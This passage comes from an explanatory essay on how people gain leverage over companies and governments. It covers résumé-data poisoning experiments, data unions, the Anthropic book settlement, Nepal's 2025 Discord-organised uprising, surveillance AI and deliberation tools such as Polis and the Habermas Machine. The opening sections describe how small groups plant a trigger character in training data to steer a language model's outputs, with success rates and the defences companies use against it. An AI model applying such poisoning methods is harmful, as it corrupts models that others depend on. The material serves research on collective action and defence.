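Suppose the group makes up 1% of applicants, one ordinary résumé in 2,000 contains the character, and the software fits its data perfectly. In the worst case, Δ is 1, and the group's success rate is at least 1 − 99 × 1 × 0.0005, or about 95%. A group that makes up 0.1% of applicants is guaranteed only about 50%. For one person among 30,000 applicants, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing.

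The group can be this small because it competes only with the few other résumés that contain the character. With a rarer character, an even smaller group can succeed.

The theorem assumes that the site has unlimited data, so Hardt and colleagues tested the strategy by training a language model more than 2,000 times on almost 30,000 real résumés. With fewer than 100 altered résumés, the strategy succeeded almost every time. When members could change only the text of their résumés and not the labels, they needed a few hundred.

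A group that does this isn't using leverage in the usual sense, because it doesn't threaten the company with a loss or need its agreement. It can get a song recommended or an applicant shortlisted, but it can't make a company raise wages or share its profits. The benefit can also disappear if too many people copy the tactic. For example, an employer who sees every applicant labeled a "software developer" will stop relying on the label.

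Companies can also defend themselves. If they find the altered data, they can delete it, which turns the action into an ordinary data strike. Some also train their models with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the result and can weaken a group's influence. Members may face legal risks as well, since American computer fraud law might apply to some kinds of data poisoning.

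### Mistakes and rival groups

The theorem also assumes that every member follows the instructions. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) repeated the résumé experiment with members who made mistakes. Members were supposed to insert a particular character every 20 words, but some used the wrong character and the wrong label. When the group made up 0.5% of applicants, enough mistakes cut the success rate from nearly 100% to below 60%.

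A small, careful group had a higher success rate than a less careful group twice its size. With 20,000 résumés in the training data, a group of 0.25% has 50 members, and if 10% of them make mistakes, about 45 follow the plan. A group of 0.5% has 100 members, and if 40% make mistakes, about 60 follow it. Since the larger group did worse even though more of its members followed the plan, the faulty résumés seem to have lowered its success rate.

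The kind of mistake mattered as well. When members used the wrong character but the right label, groups of 0.5% or more still did fairly well. An organiser with limited time might therefore do better checking members' labels than recruiting more people. Software could help by editing each member's résumé automatically.

Separate groups can also interfere with each other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups that succeeded almost every time on their own saw their success rate fall to about 25% when another group acted at the same time. The worst conflicts come when two groups use the same signal for different purposes. In the earlier example, a group of 1% was guaranteed a success rate of 95%. If a second group of 0.5% used the same character to mean "database administrator", the first group's guarantee would fall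 to about 45%. Groups that choose different characters can still interfere with each other if the model treats the characters as similar.

*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to any number of groups and checked it on synthetic and US census data. Groups that attach the same signal to the same label can strengthen one another. Each group can calculate a guaranteed minimum success rate without knowing anything about the others, but the guarantee improves if it knows something about their plans. Groups with similar aims therefore have a reason to talk to each other, although a company could listen in.

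All these experiments used models that the researchers trained themselves. A real company can change its model, filter its data or ignore users' labels, and an outside group might not find out why its plan stopped working.

### A union for information

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that journalists, researchers, artists and other people who produce information join organisations that bargain openly with AI companies on their behalf. Consumers, local communities and religious groups could form their own. These organisations would negotiate with the companies, and with some government bodies, over payment, what the companies may use the data for and what they must report about its use.

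The case for bargaining together rests on information being cheap to copy. Suppose ten newspapers cover the same election and an AI developer needs only one reliable account. Each paper would rather accept a low price than lose the sale to another, so competition pushes the price towards zero, however much the reporting cost. If the ten sell jointly, the developer has to pay their price or go without their coverage.

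Competition law is the first obstacle to selling data jointly, as it can be for drivers who agree on minimum pay. Vincent and colleagues want competition authorities, such as the US Federal Trade Commission, to issue a "safe harbor" rule confirming that such bargaining is legal. American states may also be able to protect it under their own laws. Vincent and colleagues concede in a footnote that sellers who organise too well could form a harmful cartel.

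The proposal also needs several technical tools. A buyer can't judge data without seeing it, but may no longer need to pay once it has. An escrow system could hold the data while the developer tests whether it improves a model. Methods for estimating how much each dataset contributes would help both sides agree on a price. Records of where data came from would make it easier to catch a developer using it outside the agreement.

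None of these tools would help if the developer could copy the same material from a public website. Members would have to publish in ways that block unlicensed copying, which might reduce their readership. They would also need to stop other companies from passing the material on, since developers already train models on the output of their competitors' models.

Vincent and colleagues doubt that governments can solve the problem through regulation alone, partly because AI companies have a lot of political influence. But the safe harbor would need the same governments' support, and unions on the scale the paper describes don't exist yet. For now, the clearest example of an AI company paying a large group of people comes from a lawsuit.

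### The authors' $1.5 billion

In 2024 the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic for copying their books without permission. According to Record of Record, Judge William Alsup ruled that training AI on lawfully acquired books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that this protection did not cover the pirated copies Anthropic had downloaded. Publishers Weekly (2025) reported that the two sides agreed on a $1.5 billion settlement in late August 2025, within months of the ruling.

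Another judge gave the settlement with Anthropic final approval on 20 July 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). The settlement pays about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books. By default, authors and publishers split the payment equally for trade and university press books. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files. The authors gave up only their claims over past copying, so they can still sue over anything Anthropic does later or over what its models produce.

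The authors had nothing left to withhold, because Anthropic already had their books. Their leverage came from the threat of a court judgment. American copyright law lets a court award damages for each infringed work even if the owner can't prove a loss. The usual minimum is $750 and the maximum is $150,000, so the total for all the books on the list could have been from about $360 million to $72 billion. The authors also risked losing at trial or on appeal and getting nothing.

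The class action solved the free-rider problem without any pledges. It covers everyone who meets its definition unless they opt out, so three people could sue on behalf of the owners of nearly half a million books. Other authors didn't have to find each other, agree on tactics or pay a lawyer in advance. The lawyers took the financial risk in return for a share of the settlement, much as Tabarrok's organiser risks paying bonuses in the hope of earning a fee. The court awarded them about $102 million, or 6.8% of the fund. Smaller fees leave more for the authors but could make lawyers less willing to take on the next case.

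Software and databases helped mainly after the two sides had agreed. Administrators combined contact details from writers' organisations and more than 170 publishers, and reached rights holders for 99.5% of the books. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that people filed claims for 91.3% of the books, whereas participation in class actions is usually below 10%. A $3,000 payment made filing worthwhile, and the administrators could tell people exactly which of their books qualified.

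The settlement is weaker evidence that people can charge for training data. Anthropic told the court that it hadn't used the pirated collections to train any model it had released commercially, so it didn't have to withdraw or retrain any models. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer could avoid this kind of claim by buying the books. At $20 each, one copy of every book on the list would cost less than $10 million, under 1% of the settlement. Other courts may rule differently on training, and The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* notes that the case set no precedent for the rest of the industry.

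Most people couldn't bring a similar case over their own data. Copyright protects their posts and photographs, but not their clicks, ratings or location records. Even for posts and photographs, American courts generally award these set sums only to people who registered their work in time, and few people register everyday posts or photos.

Film and television workers have also protected their work by striking. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) cites the Hollywood strikes as a case where people whose work and likenesses can serve as data organised successfully around clear demands. But writers and actors stopped working, so the studios lost new productions as well as data. Strikes will be less effective if studios can make films without writers and actors.

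### Old data, synthetic data and small payments

A data strike can't easily undo what a company's models have already learned. European and Californian law lets people ask companies to delete their data, but a model trained on that data keeps working unless someone forces the company to retrain or delete it. In at least one case, regulators have done so. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete both its customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them. Without such orders, strikers can threaten only the supply of new data. Losing new data would soon hurt a service that recommends new television shows or predicts traffic, but a model that has already learned English grammar doesn't need more data to keep using it.

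Developers can also replace some human data with *synthetic data*, which AI systems generate. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming. Synthetic data can't provide new facts, such as who won yesterday's election or how patients responded to a new drug. Bargaining power may therefore shift towards people who can, and away from those whose writing resembles millions of existing pages. Vincent and colleagues warn that if AI companies don't reward people for producing new information, the supply could shrink and some models could get worse. Developers would have a reason to prevent that, but they could do so by paying a few specialists instead of the public.

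Even a successful union might win little money for each member. If OpenAI shared a tenth of its $50 billion in annual revenue equally among the 900 million people who used ChatGPT each week in March, each would get about $5.60 a year, which couldn't replace a wage. A union of ordinary users might do better to bargain over how the company uses their data. For example, a ban on selling their conversations to advertisers would protect every member at once.

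Much of the data that would be hardest to replace comes from paid work, such as reporting and scientific experiments. If AI systems took over those jobs, the people who had held them would have less new information to withhold. People would still generate health records and conversations. Vincent and colleagues suggest setting up trusted organisations to manage new kinds of data, such as detailed genetic records and signals from brain implants, before companies collect them. Patients who joined such an organisation early could agree on terms while a developer still had no other source of the data.

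## Protests organised online: Nepal in 2025 and the longer record

People can also put pressure on a government by disrupting public order, no matter how little their work, spending or data is worth. In September 2025 young Nepalis brought down their government in two days. They then used Discord, a chat service originally built for video gamers, to choose who should replace it.

### Five days in Kathmandu

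On 4 September the government of Prime Minister K.P. Sharma Oli banned 26 social media platforms and messaging apps that had failed to register with the authorities. Many Nepalis thought the government wanted to silence criticism. Nepal is one of South Asia's poorest countries, and people had been sharing videos of politicians' children posing with luxury cars.

Green European Journal's *Online Against an Offline State* uses archived messages from Youths Against Corruption, a Discord server (an online community), to reconstruct what followed. Shaswot Lamichhane, an 18-year-old, set up the server with Hami Nepal, a small non-profit that was helping with a protest planned for 8 September. It opened at 9.35 the night before. Discord was one of the banned platforms, but members could get round the block with virtual private networks.

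Two hours later 217 people were online, and one of them predicted a turnout of about 2,000. By midnight volunteers had built a protest website and written a document assigning people as medics, legal contacts and cleaners. They also put a code linking to the server on their banners, so that news photographs would spread it.

*Five days, five questions* (Dahal and Neupane, 2026) reports that security officials expected a peaceful crowd of about 8,000. After protesters broke through a barricade near parliament, police fired on them repeatedly over about three hours. Human Rights Watch's *Nepal* (2025) reports that security forces killed 17 protesters in Kathmandu and two elsewhere, and found no danger to life that would have justified the shooting. That evening the home minister resigned and the government lifted the ban.

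The next day crowds set fire to parliament, the Supreme Court and the main government offices, and overran most of the capital's police stations. Oli resigned early that afternoon. At least 76 people died over the two days, and accounts conflict on how they died. The army later counted 41 victims of arson, 22 protesters, 10 escaping prisoners and three police officers. But pathologists at one Kathmandu morgue told Human Rights Watch that 35 of the 47 bodies there had high-velocity gunshot wounds, more shooting deaths than the army's figures allow for the whole country.

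The army took control of the streets at about 10 pm, and its chief, Ashok Raj Sigdel, began meeting protesters that night. The question of who should lead the country went back to the server, which had grown to 160,000 members and had separate channels for fact-checking, constitutional law and research on candidates. After hours of debate, which local television broadcast, members shortlisted five people and voted. Sushila Karki, a 73-year-old former chief justice known for her anti-corruption rulings, won 3,833 of 7,713 votes. President Ram Chandra Paudel appointed her interim prime minister on 12 September, then dissolved parliament and called an election for March.

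### What the vote decided

Karki won 49.7% of the vote, just short of a majority, although Green European Journal reports more than 50%. Fewer than one in twenty members of the server voted, and the voters amounted to about 0.04% of Nepal's nearly 19 million registered voters. Half the population had no internet access. Because members used pseudonyms, it would have been hard to tell whether a voter lived in Nepal or had voted twice.

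The vote may also have confirmed a choice that a smaller group had already made. Om Prakash Aryal, who became Karki's home minister, told Dahal and Neupane that he had proposed her at army headquarters, and they report that the Discord vote came afterwards. In *How Nepali Army stabilised situation and ushered in a new prime minister*, Pokharel (2025) describes nearly nine hours of talks on 11 September that ended with the protesters' representatives nominating her. An official at the president's office told him that no other options remained once Balendra Shah, the mayor of Kathmandu, backed Karki. Many members of the Discord server had wanted Shah, a former rapper whose songs accompanied many of the protest videos, but he was out of contact.

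Still, the vote gave a divided movement a single name to put forward. The Annapurna Express reported that when more than 15 representatives arrived at army headquarters, Sigdel asked them to reach a consensus first, and they split into factions. Lamichhane thinks the poll helped because people could then explain why Karki had the job. According to Elcano Royal Institute's *Nepal elects its first female prime minister on Discord*, the army's leaders and the president accepted the result as a legitimate way out of the crisis. They did not have to accept it, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) described Karki's appointment as extra-constitutional.

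### What the army decided

The protest came together so quickly because of Discord, but Discord explains much less about why Oli resigned. Pokharel reports that on the morning of 9 September the heads of the army and other security agencies agreed not to use force against protesters and decided to ask Oli to resign. He refused at first and agreed only after the heads of the police, the armed police and the intelligence agency warned him that delay could make the crisis worse.

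One officer said the army held back because its soldiers carry automatic weapons rather than batons, and sending them in earlier might have meant a massacre. This account comes largely from the army, which has reasons to present its inaction as a choice. Nepal's human rights commission has asked why soldiers already stationed near important buildings failed to protect them. Whatever the reason, Oli no longer had anyone willing or able to clear the streets for him.

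The crowds put the security chiefs in that position, and police gunfire did more than any app to bring the crowds out on the second day. By then the server's moderators had lost control. During the march on 8 September they had told everyone to fall back from parliament, with little effect. Thousands of new members joined that night, and some called for weapons and lists of ministers' addresses. Green European Journal found that members had discussed and mapped the properties that people attacked the next day. The messages don't show who set the fires, and witnesses told Human Rights Watch they suspected political groups had joined in.

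Young people in Morocco and Madagascar also organised protests online that autumn. Morocco's security forces stayed loyal, and the government survived and promised more money for health and education. In Madagascar part of the army sided with the protesters, the president fled, and a colonel took power. All three movements could gather a crowd quickly, but the outcome depended heavily on what the soldiers did.

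Nepal's protesters knew they were taking this risk. One young negotiator asked Sigdel whether he was planning a coup, and Sigdel replied that he wouldn't have invited them if he were. He handed power to civilians, but he also suggested bringing the former king into the talks. The protesters would have had no obvious way to stop him if he had decided to stay in power.

### After the election

The protesters' allies won the election on 5 March 2026. The Rastriya Swatantra Party, founded three years earlier and led into the election by Shah, took 182 of the 275 seats, according to Reuters' *Ex-rapper Balendra Shah sweeps to power in Nepal landslide victory* (2026). No party had won a larger majority in more than six decades. Sudan Gurung, the head of Hami Nepal, became home minister. He resigned within a month over an investigation into his finances and returned to the post in June.

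Bangladesh's student protesters, who had brought down their government in 2024, formed a new party that won only six of 300 seats. Nepal's protesters instead backed a party that already had candidates and local organisers. Their largest gain therefore came through an ordinary election, in which people who had never used Discord could also vote.

They have had less success in getting anyone held accountable for the deaths. On its first day Shah's government promised to investigate the violence of 9 September, but four months later it had not begun, according to Peoples' Review's *Govt yet to launch probe into Sept 9 violence despite pledge* (2026). An earlier inquiry into the shootings found no basis for charging the security chiefs, because forensic evidence was missing and the panel couldn't establish who had fired the fatal shots. The Kathmandu Post's *Panel finds no basis to prosecute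 security chiefs over September killings* (2026) reported that the home minister refused to accept the panel's report.

A year after the uprising, injured protesters and bereaved families told The Kathmandu Post (*Gen Z uprising reshaped Nepal's politics*, 2026) that the government had not delivered the medical care and jobs it had promised them. They are a small group, and a government with about two-thirds of the seats can keep them waiting at little political risk.

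### How often such campaigns succeed

Lamichhane warns people who ask him for advice that almost all protests fail. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth has found higher, though falling, success rates among campaigns since 1900 that tried to topple a government or win independence. In Epicenter's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth says that about half of nonviolent campaigns succeeded over the whole century, but only 33% did in the eight years to 2017, the latest in the data. Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy* puts the success rate since 2010 at less than 34% for nonviolent campaigns and only 8% for violent ones. These figures don't cover campaigns for smaller demands, such as a higher minimum wage.

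Chenoweth's essay *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) attributes the decline partly to governments learning how to respond and partly to changes in the movements themselves. Average peak participation in campaigns fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% since 2010. Recent campaigns also rely too heavily on street demonstrations, which are easy to organise, and neglect strikes and other kinds of non-cooperation. Digital organising encourages this because it can bring out a crowd before anyone has planned what the crowd will do next.

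Greater brutality seems a less likely cause. According to Peace Science Digest, which summarises earlier work by Chenoweth, governments have become less likely to respond to nonviolent movements with mass killing. But smaller-scale killing has become more common. After 2007, 92% of nonviolent campaigns faced some lethal violence, compared with 80% between 1900 and 2006.

The figures for violent campaigns suggest that governments have contributed more than the movements to the fall in success rates. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's earlier book, *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), found that about a quarter of violent campaigns had succeeded. That rate has since fallen to 8%, a proportionally steeper drop than for nonviolent campaigns, and a preference for easy street marches can't explain why guerrillas are losing. Chenoweth points out elsewhere that nonviolent uprisings were already becoming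 much more common before the internet arrived, so the internet isn't needed to explain why people protest so often.

Nepal doesn't fit the pattern well. In a country of 30 million, an average campaign since 2010 would have had about 390,000 people on the streets, but the protest in Kathmandu drew tens of thousands. The protest succeeded because the killings turned a modest march into an uprising and the security forces then stood aside, neither of which organisers elsewhere can plan for.

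Chenoweth's diagnosis is also a problem for people who have lost their jobs to AI. If movements fail because they march too much and strike too little, the remedy is to withhold more labour. People with little labour to withhold would have to rely more on street protest, where results have been getting worse.

### Crowds without organisations

In *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017), the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci explains why a crowd's size can be misleading. The organisers of the 1963 March on Washington spent months arranging buses, food and sound equipment for about 250,000 people. This gave them practice in making decisions together and settling arguments. Politicians who saw the march could infer that its organisers could do other difficult things, such as run voter drives or support a long boycott.

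A movement that fills a square within days through social media may be just as large but have none of these abilities. When the government offers a concession or changes its approach, nobody has the authority to negotiate or propose a new tactic, so people often repeat the tactic that first worked. Tufekci calls this a "tactical freeze". Nepal's protesters had the same weakness when their representatives couldn't agree at army headquarters. They partly overcame it by improvising a vote, and then by using an existing party's organisation.

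Tufekci's evidence comes mainly from interviews and observation. To test whether social media causes protests, researchers need to compare places where its use differs for reasons unrelated to politics. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020), by Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, describes such a difference in Russia.

VK, Russia's largest social network, began among students at St Petersburg State University, where its founder, Pavel Durov, had studied. Early users invited friends from their home towns. A city that happened to send more students to the university in Durov's years therefore took up VK earlier than one that sent its students a few years before or after. The researchers used this chance difference to estimate how VK affected the protests that followed Russia's disputed parliamentary election in December 2011.

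"Social Media and Protest Participation: Evidence from Russia" found that 10% more VK users in a city made a protest there about 4.6 percentage points more likely (from 20% to nearly 25%, for example) and increased the number of protesters by 19%. VK doesn't seem to have done this by turning people against the government, because support for the government was, if anything, higher where more people used VK. Cities whose users were split between VK and Facebook had fewer protests. Both findings suggest that VK mattered because it helped people coordinate.

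This can be consistent with the Hong Kong experiment by Cantoni and colleagues, in which students became less likely to march after learning that more of their classmates planned to go. That experiment changed only what students believed about turnout. On a social network, people can also find out where to meet, persuade their friends, and notice who stayed at home.

Friends also affect whether people return to protests. In *Persistent Political Engagement* (2021), Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues paid some Hong Kong students to attend the 2017 march and count the crowd. Those students were more likely to march again a year later, without pay, but only if enough people in their own year and subject had also received the offer. An app that recruits thousands of strangers may therefore produce one large march and few regular protesters.

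VK made protests larger but didn't make them succeed. Vladimir Putin returned to the presidency in May 2012, and his government prosecuted dozens of protesters. By 2014 Durov had left VK, and businessmen close to the Kremlin controlled it.

### Cameras and software against protesters

Governments can also use software against a movement. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, uses records of government contracts and news reports of local unrest to examine facial recognition in China. Local governments bought more of the technology after unrest in their area.

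The researchers used the weather to test whether the purchases worked, because people protest more on fine days and officials can't control the weather. In places that had already bought more facial recognition, fine weather led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. The companies that won the contracts also produced about 50% more software over the next two years, including products for private customers, so the spending prompted by unrest helped pay for better tools.

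The measure of unrest may miss some protests because censorship can keep them out of the news. If the places that bought more cameras also became better at suppressing reports, the study would overstate how many protests the cameras prevented. Even so, the weather comparison is stronger evidence than a count of protests before and after the cameras arrived.

Surveillance may also change how a government treats people who never protest. Xu (2021), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, compared Chinese counties before and after they adopted digital surveillance systems. Afterwards, local governments spent more on security and arrested more political activists, but provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a government has to keep everybody reasonably content if it can't tell who its opponents are, but needs only to arrest a few people once it can. If he is right, surveillance weakens the threat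 of revolt that Eibl and Hertog believe led some rulers to build welfare states.

Surveillance AI is spreading. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja et al., 2023) found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy the technology from China, particularly in years of domestic unrest.

The Nepalese server shows how much information such a government could collect. Anyone could join it, including police officers, and its archive preserves thousands of messages with the time and username attached. Reading them all would once have taken a team of officials weeks, but an AI system could do it in minutes, list the most active organisers and look for clues to their real names. Organisers could use the same technology to remove threats and false rumours faster than volunteer moderators can, but only the government can use what it learns to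 arrest people.

Platforms can also weaken a protest without identifying anyone. TikTok had registered with Nepal's government, so it escaped the ban. Green European Journal reports that protest videos and live broadcasts began to disappear from TikTok during the shootings. TikTok's automated systems removed 2.82 million videos in Nepal between July and September 2025, 98% of them within a day. That total includes all videos removed for breaking TikTok's rules over three months, so it doesn't show how many were about the protests.

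### Orders that somebody has to carry out

If surveillance fails to prevent a protest, a government that decides to use force needs people to carry out the order. Police and soldiers are less willing to shoot at an unarmed crowd, because they may recognise neighbours in it or worry that they will face trial if the government falls. This reluctance is one reason nonviolent campaigns have succeeded more often than violent ones.

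Protesters can't rely on human security forces to show restraint. Nepal's police obeyed, or at least didn't hold back, on 8 September. But the killings left the police facing far more people the next day, and many officers abandoned their posts.

Refusing an order is also a collective action problem. A soldier who refuses alone can expect punishment, while a whole battalion that refuses together is probably safe. A large crowd can help by convincing each soldier that others are having doubts too.

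Automation would reduce the number of people who have to obey. Suppose a government has 10,000 police officers in its capital and needs 6,000 of them to hold back a large crowd. It loses control if more than 4,000 refuse. If it buys drones and armed robots that need only 300 operators, more than 9,700 officers would have to refuse before it ran short, and it could pick the operators from among the most loyal. They might work in another city, where protesters couldn't speak to them.

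Machines could make repression easier even without killing anyone. The officer who explained the Nepalese army's restraint said that its soldiers had automatic weapons and no batons. Drones that could drop tear gas and follow individual protesters home would have given the army a less bloody way to clear the streets, and Oli might have stayed in office. Von Knebel's point that military automation frees rulers from needing their people therefore applies to riot control as well as to war.

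A ruler with an automated force would still depend on its operators, the commander who gives them orders and the company that updates the software, any of whom could turn on him. But they would be a small group, and they could use that power to demand money or office for themselves. In Nepal the decision not to shoot rested with a handful of security chiefs, but they had to consider whether thousands of soldiers and police officers would follow them.

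## Deliberation platforms: agreement and the power to act on it

Nepal's protesters chose a prime minister on a chat server that wasn't designed for such decisions. Purpose-built *deliberation platforms* show where large numbers of people agree, and governments have used them to consult the public on taxi rules, climate policy and town planning. They help a group work out what it wants, but the officials who run a consultation can usually ignore the result.

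### How Polis finds agreement

The best-known platform is Polis, which is free and open-source. A convener sets up a Polis conversation by writing a question and some short statements about it. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can add statements of up to 140 characters for others to vote on, but they can't reply to each other.

The software then works through four steps:

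1. It puts the votes in a table, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Many cells stay empty, because few people vote on everything.
2. It uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to turn each row into a position on a two-dimensional map. People who voted alike usually end up close together.
3. It sorts the people on the map into groups of near neighbours. According to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025), it tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that separates people most clearly.
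4. It looks for statements that set each group apart, and for statements that every group supports.

To find the statements that every group supports, Polis estimates how likely the members of each group are to agree with a statement and multiplies these probabilities together. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) gives the usual name for this approach, "group-informed consensus". Suppose 100 people discuss Uber, and Polis divides them into a group of 80 and a group of 20:

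| Statement | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Uber | 95% | 10% | 78% | 0.10 |
| Make every driver carry insurance | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.56 |

A ban has slightly more supporters, but insurance scores almost six times as high because both groups like it.

This scoring helps people find a compromise, but it puts them at a disadvantage if they want something from a small, powerful group. Suppose 90% of ordinary voters want a new tax on AI companies, 5% of the companies' shareholders agree, and Polis identifies the shareholders as a separate group. The tax would score 0.045, while a proposal to study the matter further, with 60% support in each group, would score 0.36.

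The groups Polis reports depend partly on the software's settings. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examined 119 Polis conversations containing almost 6.9 million votes. Polis always reports between two and five groups, so it shows a divided public even when opinion has no clear divisions. Conveners also have a lot of influence, because they write the first statements, reject others and decide who hears about the conversation. Participants had access to fewer than half of the statements people wrote. Gelauff advises conveners to run their own analysis after a conversation closes, because the reported groups can't be reproduced from the votes alone.

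*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) adds two mathematical objections. Principal component analysis was not designed for yes-or-no data, and the grouping method can put someone in a group whose typical member is far from them on the map. Gelauff also cites a randomised trial in which a nationally representative sample compared summaries of a conversation. Participants felt better represented by a summary based on voting theory than by the one from Polis.

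### Taiwan's rules for Uber

Taiwan's government turned to online consultation after a political defeat. In 2014 students occupied parliament for more than three weeks to stop a trade deal with China, and the ruling party lost heavily in local elections later that year. A minister then asked g0v, a community of volunteer programmers, to help create a way for the public to discuss new laws. The result was vTaiwan, which volunteers ran with government officials.

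In 2015 vTaiwan held a consultation on Uber, whose drivers were carrying passengers without taxi licences. Participants voted on statements in Polis and split into two main groups, one for Uber and one against. Statements that simply praised or attacked the company appealed to only one group, so anyone who wanted wider support had to write something the other side could accept. The groups came to agree on requirements such as insurance and registration for drivers. Officials then put these points to Uber and the taxi associations in a meeting broadcast online.

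In 2016 Taiwan's transport ministry created a new class of taxi that could take bookings through an app and didn't have to be yellow. Uber kept using unlicensed drivers until Taiwan raised the maximum fine to NT$25 million, about US$800,000. The company suspended service in February 2017 and returned two months later, working with licensed car-hire firms.

The state had leverage over Uber because it could impose fines large enough to hurt the company. The people who voted in Polis withheld nothing from Uber. Polis, which Gelauff describes as one of several tools in the consultation, helped officials see which rules both sides would tolerate. The government had a reason to listen because protesters and voters had just shown how much they could damage it politically.

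By 2018 vTaiwan had dealt with 26 issues, and its supporters said about 80% of them had led to government action. "Action" can mean anything from a new law to revised guidance, so the figure doesn't show how much participants won. Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped set up vTaiwan, complained to MIT Technology Review that year that the platform had no power, because the government didn't have to follow its results.

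Official use of vTaiwan later declined, but volunteers kept it going. They have since used Polis to discuss AI regulation, and it identified five opinion groups among the participants. They have also held events where people debated the most divisive statements face to face. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* proposes measuring such events by how far opinions move and how closely participants agree, but neither measure would show whether a ministry changed anything as a result.

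Taiwanese ministries must reply to any petition that gets 5,000 signatures on Join, the government's official petition site, but they can refuse the request as long as they explain why.

### The Habermas Machine

Polis can show that most people support a statement, but somebody has to write the statement first. Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI system to write such statements. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) calls it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions.

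Typically, five people each write a private paragraph about a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements from these paragraphs. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a simulated election based on those predictions selects the leading ones. The group ranks these and criticises the winner, again in private. The system then uses the criticism to write new statements, which the group also ranks.

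The simulated election must handle nearly identical drafts. Suppose three of the five people want a compromise, and the model writes three versions of it. If those three each voted for a different version, a statement that only the other two people liked would win by two votes to one. The researchers therefore chose a voting rule whose result doesn't change when someone adds a near-copy of an existing option.

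The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each group a human mediator. The mediators had some training but were not professionals, and they earned a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but participants endorsed them more strongly even when the researchers controlled for length.

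Participants preferred the statements revised after criticism to the originals about two-thirds of the time. The revised statements also gave more weight to minority opinions. People in the minority on a question made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, according to the researchers' text analysis.

The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's, so a 3–2 split scores 20 points and a 4–1 split scores 60. In the three main samples, totalling 1,692 people, agreement rose by about eight points, as if one in every five groups had gone from a 3–2 split to 4–1. In the first sample, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement did not rise in groups whose members read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator.

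Human mediators may have a similar effect. In an exploratory analysis, groups also converged when they preferred the human's statement. The machine's main advantage may therefore be speed, since it writes a statement in seconds while a person needs several minutes.

Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. After deliberation, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit didn't change. The assembly had no expert witnesses, and the machine doesn't check facts, so a misinformed group could produce a misinformed statement.

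The experiments measured agreement among the participants but did not test whether a statement would influence anyone in power. An agreed statement could still help a union or a tenants' group that had some other way to press its demands. It could also supply the demands that the national strike card still lacks.

A group that deliberates in private may also be harder to organise afterwards. Five strangers who each write to a machine may produce a good statement without ever speaking to each other. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives people no opportunity to form relationships, and Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human side of deliberation. Social ties matter for leverage because they help bring people back to protests, as they did in Hong Kong.

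The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* notes that there has been little empirical work on how well language models support deliberation. Some people may not want to take part. In a 2025 survey experiment with 1,850 Germans, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found that people were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by a human, and expected it to be worse. Tessler and colleagues told participants that an algorithm wrote the group statements, but those participants had already signed up.

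### Bowling Green's online town hall

In early 2025, Warren County, Kentucky, used Polis to ask residents what they wanted the area to be like in 2050. The county, which includes the city of Bowling Green, has about 150,000 people and expects 233,000 by then. A local strategy firm ran the consultation, "What Could BG Be?", with Jigsaw, a unit of Google.

The results report, *We Asked. You answered*, records that 7,890 residents voted 1,034,868 times in 33 days. About 5% of the population took part, casting an average of 131 votes each. County News' *AI-powered town hall gives thousands a voice in county planning* reports that they also contributed 3,940 different ideas, and that fewer than 200 people usually attend the county's public meetings.

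Jigsaw's AI tool, Sensemaker, sorted the ideas into topics and summarised them. Residents submitted 330 ideas about entertainment venues and activities, 209 about roads and traffic, and 100 about affordable housing. Doug Gorman, the county's elected leader, told the Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?* that more than 80% of the feedback on redeveloping the riverfront had been positive.

The organisers stored no demographic data, so it is impossible to tell how well the voters represented the county. Volunteers did try to reach a wide range of people by visiting soup kitchens, flea markets and the queue at the driver licensing office. Anonymity also makes it harder to spot someone using AI to submit opinions in bulk. A national follow-up, described in PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide*, avoided the first problem by selecting about 2,500 Americans at random and making sure the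 sample was representative.

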